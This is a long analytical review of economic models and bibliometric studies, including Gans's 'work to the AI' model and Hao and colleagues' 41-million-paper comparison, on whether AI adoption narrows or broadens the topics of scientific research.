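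### Gans: scientists who "work to the AI"

In these two models, the scientist uses the AI. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) asks what happens when the people who rely on scientific results have the AI instead. The model extends one by the economists Carnehl and Schneider, in which scientists choose how far to go beyond what is known.

Questions lie along a line, like doses of a drug, and each question has one answer. The answers follow a random path called Brownian motion, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Scientists have found some of the answers, and people can guess the others from them. At a distance d beyond the last known point, the variance of the guess (its average squared error) is d. Between two known points that are X apart, at a distance d from one of them, it is

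variance = d(X − d) / X.

This is largest halfway, where it equals X/4.

Decision-makers, such as doctors choosing a dose, get a payoff of 1 from a perfect answer and 1 − variance/q from a guess. They would rather do nothing when the variance exceeds q, so q represents how much error they can tolerate. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries help these people. A discovery at a distance d beyond the frontier is worth

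V(d) = d − d²/(6q).

The first term is the value the newly covered stretch would have if every answer in it were perfect. The second subtracts the loss from guessing the answers to questions between the two known ends. V is highest at d = 3q. Longer steps also take more effort to research, so scientists choose steps between 2q and 3q. Carnehl and Schneider find that these steps are too short for society as a whole, because scientists ignore how their discoveries help later researchers.

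Gans then gives the decision-makers an AI that interpolates. It perfectly answers any question between two known points no more than a distance X_A apart, but doesn't help with any others. Given trials at 10 mg and 50 mg, it might predict the effect of 30 mg, but not of 100 mg. If the scientist's step is no longer than X_A, the AI removes the loss from guessing and the discovery is worth the full d. A discovery from a longer step is still worth only V(d).

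The result is easiest to see when research costs almost nothing. Let q = 10. Without AI, the best step is 30, which is worth 30 − 900/60 = 15. The scientist compares this with a step exactly as long as the AI's range:

| AI's range | Value of a step of that length | Value of the usual step of 30, without AI | Scientist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 (AI ignored) |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 (shorter step) |
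| 40 | 40 | 15 | 40 (longer step) |

In general, scientists ignore an AI with a range below 1.5q, shorten their steps to match its range if that is between 1.5q and 3q, and lengthen their steps if its range is above 3q. Gans calls the effect on novelty "non-monotonic" because novelty stays flat, drops and then climbs as AI improves. In the middle range, scientists "work to the AI", taking shorter steps so that others can use the AI on their results.

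Gans imagines drug researchers who would normally raise the dose by 50–70% between trials. They would ignore an AI that could fill gaps of 10–15% between tested doses, take smaller steps with one that could fill gaps of 30–40%, and take larger steps only with one that could fill gaps of 60% or more. The percentages are illustrative.

The June 2025 version of the paper states that the middle range disappears when research is expensive enough. This doesn't seem to follow from the assumptions. If an AI's range exactly equals the step a scientist would have taken anyway, the AI makes that step more valuable at no extra cost. The scientist therefore strictly prefers to use it, and would still prefer it if its range were very slightly shorter. So the drop in novelty should occur at any research cost, although its size and position may vary.

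Over time, scientists who start from a single known point advance in equal "stepping stones", each exactly X_A long. They also gain a new reason to fill old gaps, because one study can split a gap that is too wide for the AI into two that it can cover. For example, if the AI's range is 25 mg and the known doses are 10 and 50 mg, a trial at 30 mg splits the 40 mg gap into two 20 mg gaps, both within the AI's range. "Moonshots", discoveries far beyond the frontier, therefore become more valuable, because a single follow-up study may let the AI cover everything in between.

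Gans describes the shorter steps in the middle range as an efficiency gain, since users get perfect answers in return. That is true for today's users, but in the paper's welfare analysis, a planner who also cared about future discoveries would keep taking the longer steps through part of that range. The scientist and the planner make the same choice only when the AI's range is large enough.

The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that AI can only interpolate. An AI that could answer questions beyond the last known point would change the model completely. The assumption that the AI's range ends sharply matters less, since Gans argues that a gradual limit would only smooth the transitions. The second main assumption is that decision-makers are the ones using the AI. The abstract of the current version treats AI for scientists separately, and Gans finds that it encourages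 consolidation by making work in established areas easier. The hopeful part of the theory therefore applies to tools for decision-makers, but for research assistants the theory implies narrower work, at least as long as they only interpolate.

Gans cites AlphaFold and Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, as cases where scientists now choose problems at the edge of what the tool can do. These examples fit the model loosely at best. Lean checks proofs and doesn't fill in answers between known results, and choosing such problems is compatible with several other theories.

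### When rivals have the same AI

The models so far leave out competition. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. One of its examples is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

Each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines are. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn larger profits. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovator displaces it. AI performs some share of the research tasks and, by assumption, helps distant combinations proportionally more, so every AI in this model is frontier-expanding in Sun and colleagues' sense. In the main simulation, automating half of the tasks multiplies the rate of discovery by about 1.65 at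 distance 1 and by 2.72 at distance 2.

As AI does more of the tasks, firms first pursue more distant discoveries, then closer ones. In the main simulation, distance peaks when AI does about 80% of the tasks. The peak comes at about 25% in a version where distant discoveries are more rewarding but also more attractive to followers, and where new firms can enter more easily.

The reason lies in how long a monopoly lasts. Its value is

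value = yearly profit / (discount rate + yearly rate of displacement).

Suppose the discount rate is 5%. A near innovation earns 1 a year and faces displacement at a rate of 2% a year, so it is worth 1/0.07 = 14.3. A distant innovation earns 1.5 a year but faces displacement at 4%, because it opens up a new area that attracts rivals. It is worth 1.5/0.09 = 16.7. If AI makes everyone faster and multiplies both displacement rates by ten, the near innovation is worth 1/0.25 = 4.0 and the distant one 1.5/0.45 = 3.3. A firm equally likely to achieve either would then choose the near one instead of the distant one.

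This reversal happens only if competition speeds up and distant discoveries attract more follow-up research than near ones. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that if follow-up opportunities do not depend on distance, more automation never shortens the distance that firms choose. It is reasonable to assume that distant discoveries attract more follow-up research, since a new field gives rivals more to do than a small refinement does. However, the simulations use illustrative parameters, so neither 80% nor 25% is a forecast.

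The mechanism applies better to companies than to universities, because a company loses its profits when a rival's product replaces its own. A scientist keeps the credit for a discovery that others build on, and gains citations from their work. If Bazzichi and colleagues are right about firms, academic research could keep moving into unfamiliar areas after commercial research has returned to familiar ones.

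Shorter distances do not necessarily slow progress. In the main simulation, knowledge keeps growing faster as automation increases, because more frequent discoveries make up for smaller ones. With the alternative parameters, growth peaks at about 70% automation and then slows. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms choose shorter distances than would be best for society whenever a typical innovation adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, as nearly any real innovation would. This result takes the number of research firms and the level of automation as given.

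### The monoculture argument

All these models measure the distance between questions that someone could study with the available methods. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are more concerned about questions that scientists stop considering at all. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An "Oracle" digests the literature, a "Surrogate" supplies data (for example, by simulating human participants), a "Quant" analyses data and an "Arbiter" reviews papers. The roles reinforce each other. Surrogates produce datasets so large that only Quants can analyse them, and the many papers that result create work for Arbiters and Oracles.

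"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" warns of two kinds of monoculture. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists favour questions and methods that suit AI and neglect the rest. In a "monoculture of knowers", a single standpoint, which comes from the training data and the developers, replaces the different standpoints of many researchers. Scientists then overlook the narrowing because of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which they believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI can test. For example, a psychologist with simulated participants could try hundreds of questionnaires in an afternoon and think the research was broad, while studying nothing that requires observing people in person.

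The first kind of monoculture works largely like the data-reinforcing tool, because anything that makes some questions easier to study draws effort away from others. The second kind has an effect that a model of a single researcher can't capture. Suppose there are ten directions and ten scientists, each of whom overlooks a different one. Nine scientists can still see each direction. If all ten instead rely on the same AI model, and the model leaves out one direction, they all miss that direction, even though each scientist still misses only one.

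Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not remove the risk, because it comes from how scientists decide what to trust. More human-like tools might even increase it by encouraging uncritical trust. The argument is convincing about the illusion, since a more capable assistant gives its user fewer reasons to look elsewhere, but it is less convincing about breadth itself. A model that could handle questions that earlier ones couldn't would widen what AI-assisted scientists can study, whatever they believed about it. Their evidence is also mainly research on when people trust AI, and they don't measure whether monocultures have formed.

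Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science", which gets better at prediction within current models and worse at asking new kinds of questions. Its example is electromagnetism, whose equations implied waves that nobody had detected and that eventually led to radio. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without anyone ever discovering radio. This example counts against systems that only predict, but much less against an AI research agent told to look for simpler theories and work out what they imply. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly objects that arguments about the language models of July 2025 do not rebut claims about very different future systems.

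### Could AI escape historical lock-in?

The opposite case starts from the idea that human science is already stuck. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small improvements. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, because every small change from there makes the result worse. Mabrok attributes science's getting stuck to habits of thought, notation, institutions such as peer review, and wars and political power.

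One of Mabrok's examples is geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878 as a single language for several kinds of geometry. Clifford died young, and a less general but easier to teach rival system took over. Physicists used vectors, tensors and other separate tools for most of a century before David Hestenes began to revive Clifford's algebra in the 1960s.

AI learns from the record of this same science and so might repeat it, a problem Mabrok calls the "bootstrap paradox". Mabrok gives several reasons to think AI could get around it. The record includes abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and an AI system can compare forgotten methods with current problems far more exhaustively than a person can. The record also includes unsolved problems and anomalies, which may share a common cause. Mabrok's main argument is that AI inherits the content of past science without the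 things that keep people loyal to it, such as a career to protect or a doctorate in a particular method. *Why and how to embrace AI such as ChatGPT* made a milder version of this argument in 2023, that language models and people have different biases, which may partly offset each other.

The weak point is the assumption that a language model can learn the content of science without scientists' habits. Scientific writing is full of judgements about which ideas are promising and which are dead ends, and a model learns to reproduce those too, even though it has no career of its own. Human reviewers and funders also still decide which of an AI's suggestions get money. Biases offset each other best when people use AI alongside their own judgement or use many different models. If everyone defers to one model, its bias replaces theirs.

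Geometric algebra shows that science can leave good ideas behind. But a person recovered it without AI, so it is not evidence that AI would recover such ideas. Mabrok also acknowledges the opposite danger, that AI could deepen the lock-in by making existing frameworks so productive that researchers would give up too much by leaving them. This is the opportunity cost from Sun and colleagues' model, applied to whole theories instead of single projects.

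### Observations that would separate the theories

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover less topical ground. Data-reinforcing tools, Gans's middle range and a monoculture could each produce this result, so an overall narrowing would not tell us which theory is right. But each theory also makes more specific predictions.

Researchers could test Sun and colleagues' model by measuring the success rates of projects at several distances from known work, with and without a tool, and then checking whether scientists moved in the direction that r implies. They would need records of failed projects, which funders could collect by giving a tool to a random half of grant winners and following every project to its end.

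Gans's model predicts that distances between new results and old ones will cluster just inside the range of the AI that decision-makers use, and that the whole cluster will jump when a better version comes out. It also predicts that projects in the middle range will become less novel and more reliable at the same time. Evidence that distances changed smoothly, or changed just as much in fields where nobody applies the results with AI, would count against the model.

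A retreat from distant work while AI is still making such work more likely to succeed would be evidence for Bazzichi and colleagues' model. None of the other formal models predicts this if r keeps rising with distance. The retreat should be stronger in industries where rivals quickly displace each other, and weaker where patents last longer or where discoverers keep the credit.

Researchers could test Messeri and Crockett's argument by asking AI users how widely they think they search, then checking the answers against the methods and questions in their projects. They could also randomly assign different language models to laboratories. If there is a monoculture of knowers, laboratories that share a model should end up with more similar projects than laboratories that don't.

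Researchers could test Mabrok's claim with a language model trained only on texts from before a certain year. They could ask it to rank the competing approaches to problems that were open at the time, including approaches that most experts had dismissed but that later succeeded. If the model ranked these higher than the experts did, it would lack some of their habits, whereas rankings that followed prevailing opinion would show that it had learned those habits along with the content.

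## The 41-million-paper comparison of research with and without AI

Most models of project choice predict that AI narrows research under some conditions. The largest attempt to find that narrowing in published work is a January 2026 *Nature* article by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans. They compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, in a set of 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. They found that scientists who use AI have more successful careers, but that papers using AI, as a group, cover a narrower range of topics. The career advantage is much smaller when similar scientists are compared. The finding of narrower coverage is more robust, but it applies only to papers that use AI and doesn't establish that science as a whole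 has narrowed.

### Finding the papers that use AI

The team trained a classifier to recognise AI use from papers' titles and abstracts. They started from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and gave it papers from eight AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research, with a random 1% of the remaining papers as counterexamples. They then used the trained model to find other journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, and retrained it on papers from the longer list. The final classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the 41 million. An earlier version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), had flagged 1,068,694 of 67.9 million papers.

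Twelve people with experience in AI research checked the classifier by labelling 1,320 papers, with three people reading each paper. They agreed almost perfectly with each other. The classifier's F1 score against their majority verdict was 0.875, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed papers).

One group of 16 recent geology papers had an F1 score of 0.941, or 16/17, which requires eight correct flags and one error. About half of those papers therefore used AI, compared with under 1% of the full dataset, and the scores for the other recent groups fit the same pattern. A sample like this is good for checking whether the classifier flags papers wrongly, but poor for checking how many AI papers it misses. If 1% of the unflagged papers used AI, the classifier would have missed about 410,000 papers, more than it found, but a test sample with 660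 unflagged papers would contain only about seven of them.

Neither kind of error is likely to have created the main result. Even with 410,000 missed papers, the comparison group would still be 99% free of AI. False flags put ordinary papers into the AI group, which probably makes the group look more varied than it is. (In one example, the classifier flagged a geology paper from 2006 because it contained the words "deep" and "representing", which had nothing to do with deep learning.)

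An "AI paper" here is one that the classifier identified as mentioning AI methods in its title or abstract. These methods include logistic regression, which many scientists would call ordinary statistics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss subtle and unmentioned uses of AI.

### The career advantage

Scientists who had used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, AI users averaged 183 citations a year and others averaged 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). AI users also became project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.33 years compared with 8.70 for others.

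These figures compare different people, and some of the gap would exist even if AI had no effect. A scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. Suppose every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance.

In a fairer comparison in the supplement, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts up to that point. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year. In a similar comparison that matched scientists by output, AI users published 9.61% more papers. The researchers conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. It may, but these differences are much smaller than the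 original threefold and nearly fivefold ones, which suggests that most of the original gap reflects who takes up AI. Matching on early citations also can't account for every change that might coincide with adopting AI, such as a move to a richer laboratory.

The earlier promotion may be partly a result of smaller teams. Hao and colleagues count the last author of a paper as the project leader. AI papers have 5.57 authors on average and other papers 6.90, and since every paper has one last author, members of smaller teams come last more often. Junior scientists account for most of the difference in team size, averaging 1.99 per AI paper and 2.89 per other paper. AI might therefore speed up the careers of junior scientists who are on a team while reducing the number of places for them.

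### How much narrower the AI papers are

The median knowledge extent, the distance from the centre of a batch to its farthest paper, was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The extent was smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Their entropy was also lower, so the result doesn't depend on a few outlying papers.

In the abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%, but that figure is the reduction in a length. If the radius of a circle shrinks by 4.63%, its area shrinks by 9%, and the volume of a ball with that radius shrinks by 13%. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, of which about 135 are enough to capture 90% of the variation. In 135 dimensions, the same reduction in radius would shrink the volume by 99.8%. AI papers obviously don't miss 99.8% of scientific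 topics, but there is no better reason to think that they miss 4.63%. The figure can be used to rank groups of papers by breadth, but not to calculate the share of topics they cover.

The contraction does appear to be stable. Between the two versions of the study, the team changed the dataset and cut the number of AI papers by more than two-thirds. The career results moved a lot and the collective results hardly at all:

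| Result for AI compared with non-AI | 2024 version | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 1.67 times as many | 3.02 times as many |
| Time to project leadership | about 4 years shorter | 1.37 years shorter |
| Knowledge extent | 4.96% smaller | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among follow-on papers | 24.4% lower | 22% lower |

Hao and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 23.6 million papers that appear in the Web of Science, with a different formula for distance, and with the embeddings compressed to 135 dimensions. AI papers spanned a narrower range each time. The reported significance levels add little further evidence, because they were calculated from 1,000 random samples per field drawn from the same papers, and with enough samples even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

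A more serious worry is the age of the papers. The use of AI has grown roughly exponentially, so a random thousand AI papers come mostly from recent years, while a random thousand other papers are spread much more widely over 45 years. Scientific subjects and vocabulary change in that time, which could make the non-AI sample look broader. The researchers don't describe matching their samples by year, but they repeated the comparison using only the 4.8 million papers published since the start of 2023, and AI papers still had the smaller extent. This is probably the most valuable check in the supplement, because it makes age an unlikely explanation for the result.

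### "Lonely crowds"

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Citations to AI papers are more concentrated than citations to other papers. The top 22.2% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations to AI papers, and the Gini coefficient is 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for others.

The researchers describe the pattern as a star, with many papers linked to one famous paper but few linked to each other, and call the result "lonely crowds". Xu, one of the researchers, gave AlphaFold as an example in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026). Xu said that scientists drawn to it think about how to build on it before anyone else does, and that "if we all climb the same mountains", other fields go unexplored.

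Researchers who don't read each other's work may duplicate it. To look for such duplication, the team sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In about 9% of the pairs, one paper cites the other. The median distance between papers was 18.11% larger in pairs without such a link. But the closest unlinked pair was 76.51% closer together than the closest linked pair, which the team interprets as a sign of overlapping research by people unaware of each other.

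This is weak evidence of duplication. There were more than ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, and the minimum of a larger sample tends to be lower. The embedding model also learned from citations, so it tends to place papers that cite each other close together. The evidence about AI is weaker still, because the comparison doesn't separate AI papers from others.

The popularity of AI papers could also explain the lower engagement. In the earlier example, ten citing papers had 9 links among them, for an engagement of 20%. If 20 papers cited the work instead, and cited each other at the same rate per paper, there would be 18 links out of a possible 190, and engagement would fall to 9.5%. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the team doesn't describe any adjustment for this. The difference in citations could account for the whole 22% drop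 in engagement.

One result, however, suggests that an individual paper that uses AI influences a wider range of research than one that doesn't. Hao and colleagues measured the distance between each paper and the papers that cite it, and found that it was 3.46% larger for papers that used AI.

This can be true even if AI papers as a group cover less ground. Suppose two AI papers are 1 unit apart on a line, and the papers citing them reach 3.1 units beyond them on either side, so the whole group spans 7.2 units. Two non-AI papers are 4 units apart, and the papers citing them reach only 3.0 units beyond them, so that group spans 10 units. The AI group is narrower because its two original papers are closer together, even though each has a broader following. Hao and colleagues therefore conclude that the contraction doesn't come from the work each AI paper inspires.

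The wider following also suggests a more encouraging explanation for the missing links, which is that scientists may cite an AI paper because they use it as a tool. A program that outlines objects in images might help one laboratory measure tumours and another map glaciers, and the two would have no reason to cite each other. Low engagement would then be a sign of how widely the tool had spread. However, the supplement reports that AI papers have lower disruption scores on average than other papers, which counts against this explanation. Fang and Evans found that many "disruptive" citations go to self-contained components such as software, so one would expect higher scores if scientists cited AI papers mainly as tools. But the disruption index performs poorly in other tests, so both explanations remain open.

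### Why AI research might gather where the data are

The team attributes the contraction to AI's need for data. They propose a feedback loop, summarised by Zhao, in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI attractive, and the advances that follow draw more scientists to the same problems.

To test the explanation, Hao and colleagues sorted the papers into 1,883 topics and looked for features of a topic that went along with heavy use of AI. They ruled out several alternatives:

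| Possible reason for heavy AI use in a topic | How they measured it | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| The topic already had more impact | Citations and disruption of its non-AI papers | Below 0.1 |
| Funders favour AI work in the topic | Funding records from 32,437 agencies | Below 0.1 |
| The topic has more data | How often its papers use words such as "data" and "dataset" | 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 in 2015–2022, 0.43 from 2023 |

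The researchers also considered whether some topics are more suited to AI, and rejected this because non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. That is a poor test unless it adjusts for the size of the two groups, because non-AI papers outnumber AI papers by about 130 to 1 and would supply most of the citations under almost any theory.

Data abundance is clearly the best of the predictors tested, but it is a modest one. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics, and the earlier figure of 0.24 accounts for only about 6%. The measure is also partly circular. People who train a neural network usually mention their dataset in the abstract, so a topic may contain more data words because it contains more AI papers. A count of the datasets available before researchers in each topic began using AI would be more convincing.

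Another of the team's checks raises a problem for their explanation. They divided the topics into ten tiers by data abundance and compared AI and non-AI papers within each tier. AI papers still covered less ground in every tier. As Hao and colleagues say, this is evidence that the contraction is robust. But if AI papers were narrower only because they gather in data-rich topics, the difference should largely disappear among topics with similar amounts of data. Either the data measure is too crude, or something else also makes AI papers resemble each other. AI users within a topic may gather around a few standard datasets, or the method itself may make their papers more alike.

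If the data explanation is right, new data may help. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist who studies science, told Zhao that scientists should build better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI, and that pushing them away from data-heavy work would not improve science. Evans and the team also want AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of observations, since current systems mostly analyse existing data. Both proposals are meant to turn AI from a data-reinforcing tool into a frontier-expanding one, in the terms of Sun and colleagues.

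### Similar subjects or similar methods

The embedding model takes a paper's title and abstract as input, and these describe the method as well as the subject. Two papers that report the accuracy of a neural network share many words, even if one is about skin cancer and the other about earthquakes. They may also cite some of the same computer-science papers, and the model was trained to place papers with related citations near each other.

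A small effect of this kind would be enough. Suppose the farthest paper in both groups is 10 away from the centre in subject. In the non-AI group, it is also 3 away in method, because scientists there use many different methods. In the AI group, everyone uses much the same method, so the distance in method is zero. If subject and method are separate directions in the embedding space, the total distances are

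non-AI: √(10² + 3²) = 10.44, and AI: √(10² + 0²) = 10.

The AI group's extent is 4.2% smaller, close to the reported contraction, although the two groups study equally varied subjects.

None of the published checks excludes this possibility, because changing the distance formula, compressing the embeddings or switching databases leaves the shared vocabulary in place. A better check would compare AI with another popular technique. Hao and colleagues did this for citations, using papers with "nano" in the title. Early nanotechnology papers also attracted extra citations, but unlike AI papers, they eventually lost that advantage. The team doesn't report the knowledge extent of nanotechnology papers. If those papers, or papers that use mass spectrometry, also covered about 5% less ground than the rest of science, the contraction would be a property of techniques in general. Researchers could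 also remove the words that describe methods from every abstract and embed the texts again.

Other researchers have since chosen measures that depend less on a single distant paper. For example, *Embedding or bridging?* (2026) uses the 90th percentile of the distances between a paper's references, and *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) uses the average distance from a paper to its 50 nearest neighbours. These measures handle outliers better, but any measure based on the same embeddings still mixes subject and method.

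### From a narrower group to a narrower science

Even if AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects, there are too few of them to narrow science much by themselves. They make up 0.75% of the dataset, so a random thousand papers from the whole literature would include about seven or eight. The other 992 or so would nearly always determine the knowledge extent, and a 4.63% contraction within the AI group would barely affect it. AI papers make up a larger share of recent work, but they are still a small minority.

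AI could narrow science only by changing what other scientists do or by drawing people away from less crowded subjects. Suppose a geologist gives up fieldwork on an obscure rock formation to train a neural network on satellite images. Science loses a direction if the fieldwork stops, but not if a colleague takes it over or the geologist does both. These cases look the same in a comparison of AI and non-AI papers. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow whole fields over time, as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does for 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, or individual scientists before and after they take up AI.

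Following individual scientists would also help with self-selection. Scientists who analyse medical images had good reasons to adopt AI early, but they would have studied images anyway, and radiology and imaging are among the most prominent subjects of AI papers in medicine. The team matched scientists by their early careers when measuring productivity, but not when measuring breadth. Their comparisons within subfields and within tiers of topics rule out some broad differences between AI users and others, but the people who took up AI may still have been those already working on their subfield's most standardised problems.

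Hao and colleagues are inconsistent about causation. They say in their discussion that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact", but their abstract states that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics. Early reactions mostly followed the abstract. Lisa Messeri, who wrote about scientific monocultures with Crockett, told Zhao that scientists need to reckon with a tool that "benefits individuals but destroys science". The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) was more cautious, suggesting that the numbers be treated as specific to their context and that the contraction isn't necessarily bad.

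The supplement offers some support for that last point. Across 252 subfields, knowledge extent had almost no correlation with average citations or disruption scores. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that diversity does not harm a subfield and probably gives researchers more options. The result equally supports the view that a narrow focus does no harm. Neither conclusion is secure, because the benefit of an unusual direction may take decades to appear and may appear in a different subfield.

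### What the data can't cover

Most of the evidence comes from before chatbots. Papers from 2023 onwards make up about 12% of the dataset, which ends in March 2025. In the team's ranking of the methods that AI papers use, convolutional neural networks, which mostly analyse images, came first every year from 2023 to 2025, and support vector machines came second. Language models rose from sixth in 2023 to fourth in 2024 and third in 2025.

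The results for recent papers agree with those for earlier decades, but Hao and colleagues call them a starting point for further research. They warn that the period is short and the findings may be less statistically significant. They also couldn't repeat the career analysis, because two years is too short for anyone to become an established scientist and be followed for long enough.

The classifier also tends to miss the use of language models. Scientists who train an image classifier nearly always say so in the abstract, because it is the paper's method, but those who ask a chatbot which question to study next have no reason to mention it there. The study therefore provides its strongest evidence on specialised predictors and little on assistants that help people read and choose. AI research agents are almost entirely absent from papers published by March 2025. Li, another of the researchers,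 told Zhao that autonomous agents capable of scientific creativity could widen the scope of science again.

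## Other bibliometric studies and why their results differ

Several other teams have compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that AI papers crowd into a few topics, much as Hao and colleagues did. Three others found that AI papers are more novel than the rest. Much of the conflict disappears when we distinguish the sources each paper combines from the subjects the papers cover as a group. But some of the novelty is probably a by-product of how researchers measure it.

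### Few topics and one favourite source

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227.9 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints from 1960 to 2024, using records from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works that assigns topics automatically. To find AI papers, the researchers used a language model to extract the sentences about methods from each abstract, then label each method as AI or not. This excluded papers that only discuss AI, which a search for AI terms would have counted. The model's F1 score was about 0.9 when compared with human labels for 911 abstracts.

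In most of the 46 fields, the five most common topics' share of AI works was about 20 percentage points higher than the equivalent share of other works. AI works were also more concentrated when measured by entropy. Works that reported other methods were no more concentrated than works that reported no method. This only partly answers the worry that any shared technique makes papers look alike, because "other methods" covers everything from interviews to mass spectrometry.

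The catalogue may exaggerate the gap, because some of its topics are AI methods. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) searched the topic names for AI terms, and one match was "Generative Adversarial Networks and Image Synthesis". Suppose that AI papers and other papers both spread evenly over the same 20 subjects. The top five topics then hold 25% of the other papers. If the catalogue files 30% of the AI papers under a topic named after their method, each of the 20 subjects keeps 3.5%, and the top five topics hold 30% + 4 × 3.5% = 44%. The gap is 19 points, even though both groups study the same subjects equally often. Leaving out the topics named after methods would show how much of the observed gap comes from this.

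Almost 75% of AI works cited at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of other works. In nearly all fields, AI works were about as likely as other works to cite fields other than computer science. AI users therefore seem to add computer science to their reading without otherwise reading more widely.

Journals also retracted AI works more often in many fields. In dentistry the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 publications for AI works and 0.44 for the comparison group, and in education the gap was about 12 per 1,000. The pattern was much weaker in the physical sciences and engineering, where AI works had the highest rate in only 4 of 17 fields. Retractions are too rare to change the figures on topics.

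### Higher novelty, one paper at a time

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared 697,551 papers that use AI with 430,165 that don't, all from 2004 to 2024. They drew the second group from a random 2% sample of papers unrelated to AI. They found the AI papers with keywords and a language-model filter, then sorted them by AI's role. Foundational papers develop AI methods, adaptation papers modify a model for a problem in some field, and tool papers apply an existing model as it is.

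The team measured recombinant novelty by how rarely other papers cite the same journals together, and checked whether each paper ranked in the top tenth of its field. They also checked whether the paper's title or abstract contained a phrase that no earlier paper had used and at least one later paper reused. The table shows how much more likely AI papers were to pass each test, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar factors.

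| Papers | Top tenth for recombinant novelty | Introduced a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| Tool | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adaptation | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Foundational | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The result for new phrases deserves less weight than the one for recombinant novelty because its direction depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, AI papers were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase, at 20.6% against 22.4%. Some adjustment is reasonable, since AI papers tend to be recent and there has been less time for later papers to reuse their phrases. For recombinant novelty, the unadjusted figures already differ widely, at 21.8% and 9.6%.

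Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, also found more unusual combinations. They used 93.9 million papers from 2000 to 2021 and counted a paper as AI if its abstract contained any of 25 common AI terms, which 3% did. For each of 19 fields and each year, they compared the median and 90th-percentile scores of AI papers with those of the rest. This reduced the papers to 794 data points and gave every field equal weight, so philosophy counts as much as medicine.

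AI papers were 0.69 standard deviations more novel at the median and 0.76 at the 90th percentile, as measured by Uzzi and colleagues' atypical-pairs score. They were also 0.40 standard deviations more disruptive at the median, with no significant difference at the 90th percentile. The advantages were largest in basic science and smallest, or negative, in the humanities.

Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, measured novelty from the text instead. They studied about 3 million papers from 2000 to 2022 in 80 fields where AI was common or output was large. OpenAlex had tagged about 35% of the papers with AI or machine-learning concepts. These papers had 8% higher odds than the rest of introducing a new word, about 12% higher odds of introducing a new phrase and 22% higher odds of pairing two phrases for the first time. These differences are small.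 If 20% of non-AI papers introduce a new phrase, 12% higher odds mean that about 22% of AI papers do.

The gains in new terms were larger in fields that Bianchini and colleagues call "rough", where papers tend to cite unusual combinations of sources. AI papers on drug targeting and cancer imaging did well. Those on protein families and human genetics gained citations but little novelty, and those on project estimation gained little of either or even lost some. The team suggests that AI helps most where knowledge is too fragmented for people to search unaided.

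This finding seems to fit Sun and colleagues' description of a frontier-expanding tool, but it is also compatible with AI users gathering where data are plentiful, because a fragmented field can still have plenty of data. Cancer imaging, for example, joins several disciplines and produces enormous numbers of images. The finding is also only a correlation, and Bianchini and colleagues note that inventive teams may be more inclined to adopt AI.

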